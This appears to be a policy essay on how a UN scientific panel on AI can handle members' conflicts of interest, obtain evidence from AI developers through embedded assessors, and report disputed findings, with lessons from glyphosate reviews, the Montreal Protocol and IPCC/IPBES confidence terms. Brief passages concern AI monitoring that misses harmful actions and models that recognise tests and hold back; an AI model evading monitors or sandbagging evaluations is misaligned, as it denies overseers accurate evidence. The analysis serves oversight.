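Ukraine objected to one member before the Panel had begun work. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that Ukraine saw a potential conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". The UN's own list partly supports this, since Andrei Neznamov is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, a senior post that does not involve managing the whole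 bank. A committee could have considered the objection and published an answer, but the General Assembly could only vote on the list.

None of these ties shows that a member has acted improperly, and several come with useful knowledge. Nickel, for example, researches the alignment and governance of frontier AI at Meta, so he may know most about a subject in which his employer has a great deal at stake. Tadesse has experience of projects with African governments and charities, and would raise fewer doubts contributing to a chapter on farming than to one on how Microsoft tests its models.

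### What the members declared and promised

In the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly required candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, both when they applied and, if appointed, "on an ongoing basis". This duty is broad, arguably broader than the IPCC's. But the resolution does not specify whether the declarations will be public, who should judge them or what should happen if they reveal a conflict.

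The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that each of its members is a UN "expert on mission" who has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. UN regulations on conduct and accountability also apply to them. The promise would help a member whose ministry or employer demanded a change. It does much less about conflicts of interest from shares or a salary, since a member who owns part of a company can favor it without being instructed to.

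Conflicts of interest can arise most easily when members divide the work. According to an automatic transcript of a June 2026 briefing (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that members ranked and chose the Panel's seven working groups by where they felt their expertise fitted best. Volunteers from the groups also formed a smaller team for urgent editorial decisions. All members could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts, which is a safeguard, but Bengio did not mention any check of members' interests before they took up these roles. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, acknowledged the pull of "a heavily industry-funded field" and said that the Panel had "held the line".

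### Who pays

The Panel's July report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder. It does not disclose how much each gave or which contributions were in kind. Tucker and colleagues point out that it also omits any conditions on the gifts and members' declarations of interest. They rightly call this "not evidence of capture", but the omissions leave outsiders unable to check for it.

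Their own article does better at disclosing possible conflicts of interest. A note at the end says that Virginia Dignum, one of the five researchers who wrote it, sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the editors add that their site has received Omidyar money. These few lines let readers take both facts into account.

The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public but does not require the same of members' interests. It also encourages the private sector to contribute. No AI developer is on the July list, but the rules would let one fund the body that assesses it, as long as the contribution was public. The Panel should refuse such money, or accept it only through a fund in which no company has a say or provides more than a small share.

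Tucker and colleagues propose that governments also pool their contributions, so that nobody can match a donor to a particular report. If the pooled fund covered several years, the co-chairs would also have to ask for money less often. At the June briefing, Bengio explained to governments how the Panel had prepared its report and, in the same speech, asked them to keep paying for in-person meetings.

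### The Byline Times investigation

On 21 September 2026 the Panel issued its first thematic brief, on an incident at OpenAI, with a press release titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Four days later a British newspaper challenged the Panel's independence, reporting that it had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the Panel had assessed (Ahmed, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, 2026).

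Ties of this kind are publicly documented. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. Fortune (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among its backers, and Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) adds Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organization of former Google head Eric Schmidt. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Tallinn led a 2021 investment round for Anthropic that Schmidt joined.

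How much this matters depends on the tie. The 2017 grant went to OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave the donor no shares, whereas an investor in Anthropic has money at stake. Even then, the investor's money funds LawZero, not the Panel, and Bengio is one of the Panel's 40 members. An employee of Microsoft or Google has a more direct interest in how the Panel describes OpenAI or Anthropic.

LawZero's own work is a harder case, because it is developing a system to act as a guardrail for AI agents, and a member quoted in the Panel's press release calls for new safeguards. If governments agree that these are needed, LawZero may find it easier to raise money. That is a professional interest, even in a nonprofit, whereas Bengio's well-known belief that people could lose control of AI is an opinion. A modest remedy could be for Bengio to declare the interest in the brief and leave the passages on technical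 safeguards to someone else.

The UN's reply is harder to assess. According to Ahmed's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but Byline Times is the only source for this. The word could mean that an interest had affected the Panel's work, or only that some members have interests to manage, which the founding resolution already assumed. The Panel does not appear to have published a conflict policy or its members' declarations since then. Publishing either would answer the newspaper better than a UN spokesperson's statement could.

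### A shareholder drafts a chapter

Suppose a member owns $300,000 of shares in a frontier developer and offers to draft the chapter on that developer's safety tests. The company reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests. An outside team, which also tried less common languages, found that it refused 80%.

Under a weak policy, the member declared the shares when applying, but nobody checks the declarations against the drafting assignments. The member's draft leads with the 98% and puts the outside result in a footnote, perhaps because the outside team used a smaller sample. Colleagues read the draft without knowing about the shares. Months after publication, a journalist finds out. The Panel can say that the member acted in good faith and that 39 others saw the text, and both statements may be true. But readers can't tell whether the member put the result in a footnote because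 of the sample or because of the shares, and governments that dislike other chapters have an excuse to dismiss the whole report.

Under a strong policy, members update their declarations before chapters are assigned. Suppose a member declares shares in an AI developer. A committee of three, including one outsider, finds that the holding exceeds its published threshold and that the chapter the member would draft examines the developer. It publishes the developer's name and a value range, and lets the member choose between selling the shares and working on another chapter. The member keeps the shares and moves to the chapter on farming. The first chapter's new drafters may still send the member written questions about how the relevant tests work, and the answers go into a public annex. The member leaves the room when the Panel settles its conclusions on the developer or its rivals, because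 a harsh finding about a competitor could raise the value of the shares.

The new drafters put both percentages in one sentence and explain the difference in languages and sample size. They could still make a mistake, but nobody could blame it on the shares. If the member had hidden a second holding, the committee would end the member's drafting work, ask two outsiders to recheck the passages concerned and publish their findings. Expelling a member from the UN Panel would be harder because the General Assembly appoints the members and its resolution sets out no procedure for removing them.

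Under the strong policy, the chapter loses a knowledgeable drafter, and perhaps only two or three people on a panel of 40 could take over. But the resolution lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, so it could look for a replacement without waiting for a new appointment.

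## Getting evidence that companies hold

Even members with no stake in an AI company can assess only the evidence they can see. When one side knows far more than the other, economists call it information asymmetry, and the asymmetry between frontier developers and the people who assess them is large. Developers often have sole access to:

- results of internal tests, including tests that went badly and tests of versions without safeguards
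- usage data, which show what people ask a model to do and how often it complies
- incident records and the logs of systems that monitor the company's own AI agents
- unreleased models, which staff may use for months before the public hears of them

Companies also hold less obvious evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists what Anthropic shared about whether AI was speeding up its research. The material included an internal review of Anthropic's risk report, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey.

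An assessment that uses only public sources will be biased if companies choose what to publish based on how it looks. A study from medicine shows how large this bias can be. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials with the published journal articles. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Journals had published only 14 of the other 36, and 11 of those articles presented the result as favourable. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator's figure was 51%.

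The bias in public evidence about AI is harder to predict, because developers hide good results from competitors as well as hiding bad ones. Models may therefore look both safer and less capable than they are.

A company can also mislead readers through careful wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it whether the speedup was 1.2 or 1.97. The difference mattered because METR, in its *Review of the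 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### Why two UN reviews disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller developed by the US company Monsanto. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC's 17 experts found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. In May 2016 a joint meeting of pesticide experts from the WHO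 and the UN's food agency also found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk, apparently contradicting the WHO's own cancer agency.

IARC had read different evidence from the European reviewers and the joint meeting. Its rules admit only publicly available evidence, whereas the other two also read unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to get their products approved. IARC did see some company studies in summaries that regulators had published. But when a 2015 article supplied tables from further animal studies, IARC's experts said that it gave too little detail to evaluate the results.

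Benbrook (2019) measured the effect of a similar difference in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency had also judged glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. IARC considered 118 published tests for DNA damage, and 83 of them (70%) were positive. The US agency relied mostly on unpublished company tests, and 99% of those were negative. Benbrook had been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto. The figures don't show which side was right, because companies may have designed tests unlikely to find harm, and journals may prefer positive results.

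The reviewers also asked different questions. IARC asks whether something can cause cancer at all, whereas the joint meeting asked whether glyphosate causes cancer in the amounts people eat. IARC considered both pure glyphosate and the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. EFSA assessed the pure substance and left most work on products to national authorities. IARC and EFSA also interpreted the same mouse studies differently. IARC gave weight to increases in tumours with dose, while EFSA relied more on comparing each dosed group with untreated mice, including those from earlier experiments.

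Access to company studies was only one cause of the disagreement, so giving IARC every file might not have ended it. An AI body can at least make the causes of such disputes easier to find by publishing which evidence it read, which it refused to consider and exactly what question it tried to answer.

### Disclosure rules and a retraction

In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate and to stop regulators from relying on industry's studies. The EU did neither, but it gave the public more access to the studies. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that the public interest in seeing studies of whether glyphosate causes cancer outweighed the companies' commercial interests. Since March 2021 a new regulation has required the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to publish the studies behind an application early in its review. Applicants can ask EFSA to keep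 particular details confidential but must show that disclosure would seriously harm them. Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA of a study before they begin it.

The duty to notify is probably the best of these ideas for AI. If developers have to register each test before running it, an assessment body can ask about unreported tests that it otherwise wouldn't know existed. Mie and Rudén (2023) found 35 studies of effects on the developing brain that pesticide companies had given to the US regulator. The companies had not disclosed nine of them to the EU, and outsiders could discover this only because the US regulator had the files.

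Openness did not settle the argument about glyphosate. EFSA reviewed the substance again under greater public scrutiny and reported no critical area of concern in July 2023. The EU then renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years, but IARC has kept its classification.

Reading only published work does not protect against company influence either. In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a review by Williams, Kroes and Munro (2000), which had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Emails released in US lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit. The editor also objected that its conclusions on cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies and left out other existing long-term studies. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that Monsanto's role had not amounted to authorship and had been disclosed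 in the acknowledgements.

Kaurov and Oreskes (2025) found that the review was among the most-cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. It stayed in the literature for 25 years, including eight after the emails became public. A body that accepts any peer-reviewed article may therefore accept a company's account without knowing it. To check for this in AI research, the body would need to ask who ran each test, who paid for the computing and who saw the draft.

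### Industry engineers under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, brought companies into the assessment. Governments needed to know how quickly each industry could stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the people who knew were mostly engineers in those industries. The treaty's technology panel set up committees on refrigeration, foams, solvents and halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers. Company engineers sat on these committees with officials and academics. They served as individuals, although many employers paid for their time.

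The committees learned things that no journal had published. Electronics firms used a CFC to clean circuit boards and at first thought it would be very hard to replace. Engineers from companies such as AT&T and Northern Telecom tried water-based cleaners and ways of soldering that needed no cleaning, and told their competitors what worked. The halon committee included fire-protection specialists, who found that many users could manage without the gas. In 1992 governments agreed to end halon production in rich countries by the start of 1994. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson gives these committees much of the credit for showing governments that faster cuts were feasible.

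The engineers had good reasons to be candid. Their employers wanted to learn about substitutes because the treaty already threatened their supply of CFCs. Many of the companies used CFCs but did not make them, and had no particular attachment to the chemical. Several competitors were also in the room, so an engineer who exaggerated a difficulty risked being contradicted by someone who had solved it.

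The arrangement was still risky. An engineer could play down the alternatives to protect an exemption, or favour a substitute that their employer sold. Exemptions for methyl bromide, a fumigant used on farms, caused long disputes of this kind. Chemical companies also promoted hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes. These spared the ozone layer but turned out to warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too. The committees were not to blame for that, because their task was to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, but people who supply a solution are not the best judges of its side effects. In 2012 the treaty's members adopted a code of conduct and conflict-of-interest guidelines for the panel.

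Frontier developers have weaker reasons to be candid, since no treaty threatens their product. Their engineers could probably help a UN body most with shared practical problems, such as how to record incidents so that companies can compare them. If they assessed whether a particular model is safe, they would be judging their employer's product, so an assessment body needs other ways to get that evidence.

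### Five routes to a developer's evidence

The easiest evidence to get is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. System cards are often long and informative, but the developer chooses the tests and may leave out results without saying so.

Laws can require more. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and lets the European Commission demand documents or evaluate a model itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A New York law signed in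 December 2025 gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

California's rule on redaction is worth copying. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must keep the originals for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The main weakness of the EU and Californian rules is that, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, they largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined. Two companies can therefore both comply but produce results that nobody can compare.

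Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models before and after release. They have skilled staff and can handle secret material, but where their access depends on an agreement, the developer can limit it.

The newest route is embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company under agreed terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself because some of the information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Its other evaluators have less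 access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Finally, the assessment body could review confidential files itself, as the pesticide experts do. The UN Panel on AI has no public arrangement for this.

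| Route | Who sees the evidence | Who may publish | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary system card | The developer | The developer | The developer, without saying so |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | The developer, usually in summary; the Commission, within confidentiality rules | The developer, in its public version |
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency office sees incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | The developer publishes its framework and model reports; the office publishes anonymized incident data from 2027 | The developer, with a reason |
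| Government AI institute | The institute's testers, as far as the developer agrees | The institute, under its agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | METR, without a veto | Anthropic, though METR may disclose that it did |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organizations, each within its scope | The assessors, though OpenAI may ask for a delay | OpenAI, for confidential information |
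| Confidential review by the UN Panel (hypothetical) | A few approved reviewers | The Panel | The Panel and the developer would have to agree |

METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its findings about the two companies would not come from independent teams. An assessment body that cites findings about both should tell its readers that the same group produced them.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

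METR reviewed Anthropic's documents before it had staff on site. In October 2026 it published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers read only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

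METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

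This is direct evidence that selective disclosure can bias readers' conclusions. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But anyone who relied on the public report would still have been too confident in the monitoring. METR's statement is useful even though nobody else can see the examples, because readers can learn from it that the hidden evidence makes the monitoring look less reliable.

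The next assessment was more thorough and faced heavier redaction. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

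METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could still give its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Those rights make the report much more useful than an ordinary redacted document, but outsiders still cannot check its reasoning.

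Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement on hard questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, rival companies can copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry can join the debate, and everyone can tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible, and METR's own report on OpenAI's July 2026 incident left out its prompts. Cotra also thinks it premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, evaluators should use their access to produce new evidence.

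SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to AI companies and has access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. METR's refusal of payment and its published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence against capture, but neither resolves the problem of revocable access. An evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers cannot see any criticism it withholds.

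### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

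The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot decide who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish a leak of secrets, but it can also use confidentiality rules against people who embarrass it. The dispute shows why access agreements should specify which employees may speak to an evaluator, what they may discuss, and who decides whether a conversation went too far. California's law may not protect employees who speak to evaluators. It covers certain safety staff who report a serious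 danger to state or federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators as recipients.

### A rule for evidence that readers cannot inspect

An assessment body could refuse all hidden evidence, as IARC does, but it would then have to ignore METR's finding about monitoring. If it accepted hidden evidence on the same terms as public evidence, companies could shape its conclusions by choosing what to show. A middle course needs a written rule, adopted before anyone knows which findings it will affect. It might read as follows:

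1. The report names the people outside the company who saw the evidence, and gives the length and terms of their access, who paid for the work and any close ties. If nobody outside has seen it, the report presents the finding as the company's claim.
2. Beside the finding, the report describes the kind of evidence withheld, who withheld it and the reason they gave.
3. The report separates what public evidence supports from what the hidden evidence adds.
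4. Until a second independent team has examined the hidden evidence, the body does not use its highest confidence terms for any finding that depends on it.
5. Hidden evidence may support a warning but may never be the only ground for reassurance.
6. The body rechecks the finding by a stated date or withdraws it.

The fifth condition treats good and bad news differently because a company may withhold logs that show a violation. One genuine log can show that a model broke its instructions, but even a large set of logs selected by the company cannot show that the model never does.

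METR's main estimate from November is a good test. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

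The estimate meets the first two conditions because METR disclosed its access, the redactions and Anthropic's reason for them. The third is harder to meet. Readers can see the index results, which support some acceleration but leave its size uncertain, but they cannot see most of the evidence that persuaded METR. The fourth condition would require the body to attribute the estimate to METR and avoid terms that express strong confidence. The fifth does not prevent publication, since faster progress is a warning for anyone who has to prepare safeguards. Investors may take it as good news, which is one reason to check who benefits from a disclosure. Given the pace of change, it would be sensible to recheck the estimate after six months.

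The body could then write: "METR, which had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The published index results also suggest a speedup, but they are compatible with a much smaller one."

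The body should be more cautious about two related claims. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and called that judgement substantially uncertain, so the body should either leave out the number or describe it as a guess. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, lists as a central conclusion that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. It suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. That may be right, but an assessment body should not repeat such a forecast based on redacted evidence about one company.

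The rule puts companies that cooperate at a disadvantage. If a company opens its files, awkward findings about it will be published, but if it shares nothing, readers will see only that information is missing. The body should therefore publish a table showing what it asked each developer for and what each provided, so that refusing also affects a company's reputation.

### What a UN body could obtain without legal powers

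The UN Panel cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, and its mandate to analyse "existing research" leaves unclear whether a company's internal tests count. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so most governments could not inspect them on the UN Panel's behalf.

Legal powers are not always necessary to get evidence from companies. The joint meeting of pesticide experts that assessed glyphosate for the UN cannot compel companies either, yet manufacturers send it unpublished studies because its evaluations feed into international limits on pesticide residues. Many countries use these limits when they decide what food to import, so a manufacturer that withholds its data may find it harder to sell its product. The UN Panel has no comparable incentive to offer, and a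 developer that ignores its questions loses very little. That could change if governments took the Panel's findings into account when they bought AI systems for hospitals or ministries.

Developers share evidence voluntarily when they trust the recipient or want its approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. A UN body would find it harder to win the same trust because its members come from rival countries, and a company might reasonably fear that its secrets would reach a foreign government or a competitor's employee on the Panel. The US government, which objected to the Panel's creation, is unlikely to encourage American companies to take that risk.

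The Panel could therefore write a short list of standard questions and ask embedded assessors to answer them at every company they enter, rather than begin by asking for the files. The questions could include how often monitoring missed a harmful action in a test, and whether withheld evidence made the assessor more or less worried than the public evidence. The assessors would keep confidential information private, and the Panel could compare their answers across companies. It could also ask EU and Californian officials for anonymized summaries of incident reports in the same form. Companies could still refuse to cooperate or redact information, and METR and the few other organizations with access would have considerable influence over what the Panel learned. To limit this, the Panel could ask for a second assessor whenever a finding was likely to affect a major decision.

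## Reporting evidence on which experts disagree

If a ministry asks whether AI models help untrained people make biological weapons, two members of an assessment body could read the same evidence and give opposite answers. They may disagree about the data, what a test measures, the future, or how much proof a government should need before it acts. More research helps resolve some of these disagreements but does little to resolve others.

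### Four kinds of dispute

When experts disagree over data, they trust different studies or the studies they need do not exist, so better data may settle the dispute. An assessment body can compare whom each study tested, with which model and for how long, and check whether those differences explain why the results differ.

When experts disagree about what a test measures, more results from the same test may not settle the dispute. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on it, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. One expert concludes that a novice can now get expert help. Another replies that laboratory work needs manual skills that no written test measures. The body should report the score and the conclusion drawn from it as separate findings, and ask for a different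 kind of test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists further reasons to doubt scores. They overstate a model's ability if it has memorized published answers, and understate it if the model recognizes a test and holds back.

Experts may accept the same data and still disagree about forecasts. The lowest economic forecast that the UN Panel cites is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Another is that it will raise economic output by 5% to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The body can publish each forecast with the assumption behind it and name an early sign that would favour one over another. It also has to make the forecasts comparable. The Panel's text describes a median expert forecast of about 1.2% a year by 2030 as AI's contribution to US productivity, but its footnote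 describes the same figure as total productivity growth. Productivity would probably grow somewhat without AI, so the footnote's version implies a smaller effect from AI.

Two experts may both put a risk at 2% but disagree about whether a government should act on it, because one wants proof of danger before restricting a model and the other wants proof of safety before allowing it. The IPCC faced a dispute over values in its second assessment, in the 1990s, when economists estimated the cost of deaths from climate change with a method that valued lives in rich countries more than lives in poor ones. India and other governments objected, and the economists defended the method as standard. *Knowing like a global expert organization* quotes Michael Grubb, a lead author, who later wrote that the governments "were basically right". Grubb thought the method was reasonable for a government weighing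 its own projects, but not for damage that some countries inflict on others. More data could not have settled this dispute, but the report could have shown the total under both the standard method and an equal value for every life, and left the choice to readers.

In its guide for authors, IPBES similarly treats low confidence as reducible when it comes from vague terms or limited data, and as irreducible when it comes from chaotic systems. It treats differences in world view as only sometimes reducible. Real disputes are harder to sort, because people who want to delay a decision can always ask for a larger sample. One way to sort them is to ask each side which result would change its mind. If neither can name one, the dispute is probably not about data.

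### The confidence terms of IPBES and the IPCC

IPBES authors must attach a confidence term to every key finding, and they choose the term with a four-box model. CSIRO's *IPBES four-box model* traces this model to Moss and Schneider (2000), a paper written as guidance for IPCC authors.

| | Little or weak evidence | Plenty of good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts mostly agree** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
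| **Experts disagree** | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

In the summary of its 2019 *Global Assessment*, IPBES rated it "well established" that most infectious diseases originate in nature. It gave the rating "established but incomplete" to the estimate that the loss of pollinators puts crops worth $235 billion to $577 billion a year at risk, and "inconclusive" to the idea that time in natural areas improves health. In its earlier pollination report, it rated as "unresolved" the finding that managed honeybees have changed which insects visit native plants in regions where people introduced the bees.

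The model's main advantage is that it separates ignorance from disagreement. "Experts are uncertain" could describe a question that nobody has studied or one that fifty teams have studied with conflicting results. A government might pay for research on the unstudied question, but it would do better to ask why the fifty teams disagree on the other.

IPBES also advises authors who are choosing a term to each write down a rating before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The chapter should then include a "traceable account" of the evidence behind the rating, so a reader can follow a sentence in the summary back to the research.

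Some of the advice would suit AI less well. IPBES tells authors to avoid the terms "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where possible, by rewording findings to state what is known. This makes a summary clearer, but authors who follow it too eagerly may leave out the disputes that governments most need to hear about, which in AI are often the reason a government asked for an assessment.

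The IPCC has a second set of terms, which IPBES adapted, for findings that authors can express as probabilities. "Virtually certain" means a probability above 99%, "very likely" above 90% and "likely" above 66%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. "Unlikely" means under 33%, "very unlikely" under 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" under 1%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely. Authors should use a term only if they can support it with statistics, model results or a reasoned expert estimate, and they must not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

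Even the people who write the rules can mix them up. The IPBES guide prints the three lowest terms with the wrong inequality sign, so "exceptionally unlikely" appears to mean a probability of more than 1%. IPBES also includes "virtually certain" in both sets of terms, although it warns authors not to read the four-box terms as probabilities.

### How readers misread the terms

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the probability terms on the public. They showed sentences from IPCC reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of participants read the terms as the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the words, 40% did.

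People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. In an example from Fordham University, where Budescu worked, a sentence described more frequent heat waves as "very likely". The IPCC meant more than 90%, but the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%. Adding numbers helped most with the extreme terms, for which it doubled the share of correct readings. An earlier experiment in the United States found that people's interpretations also varied with their ideology and their views on climate change.

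These participants were members of the public, whereas the IPCC writes mainly for governments and other policymakers (Herrando-Pérez, 2019). Officials who work with such reports every day may do better. But many ministers and journalists don't work with them that often, and they are unlikely to look up a table in an appendix.

Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that authors always print numbers with the words, and that they be free to give a narrower range where the evidence allows it, such as "likely (65%–75%)". An AI body should adopt both ideas from the start, since they add only a few characters per sentence. Numbers matter particularly for rare disasters, because if readers interpret every term as closer to 50% than intended, they will think a "very unlikely" event is much more probable than it is meant to be. Printing numbers only partly solves the problem, because 60% of the participants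 still misread the terms even when the numbers were printed.

### The estimate of one million threatened species

The best-known number in the *Global Assessment* shows what can happen to an uncertain estimate once it leaves the report. Purvis, in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'*, explains the calculation, which needs only four inputs:

1. There are about 8.1 million species of animals and plants. This comes from a 2011 study that used regular ratios between orders, families, genera and species in well-known groups to estimate how many species remain undiscovered in the others.
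2. About 5.5 million of them are insects, which leaves 2.6 million others.
3. About 10% of insect species are threatened, which makes 550,000.
4. About 25% of the other species are threatened, which makes 650,000.

The sum is 1.2 million, rounded to one million because the inputs were imprecise. In the second step, insects are described as 75% of species, but 5.5 million is only 68% of 8.1 million. Using 75% throughout would give about 1.11 million, which also rounds to one million.

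The first and third inputs matter much more. Purvis notes that most recent careful estimates of the number of species lie between 5 million and 20 million. With the other proportions unchanged, that range would give roughly 700,000 to 3 million threatened species. The sparse evidence on insects suggested that 10% to 15% were threatened. At 15%, the total would be about 1.48 million. Leipzig University (2022) reports that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, had considered only 0.2% of insect species.

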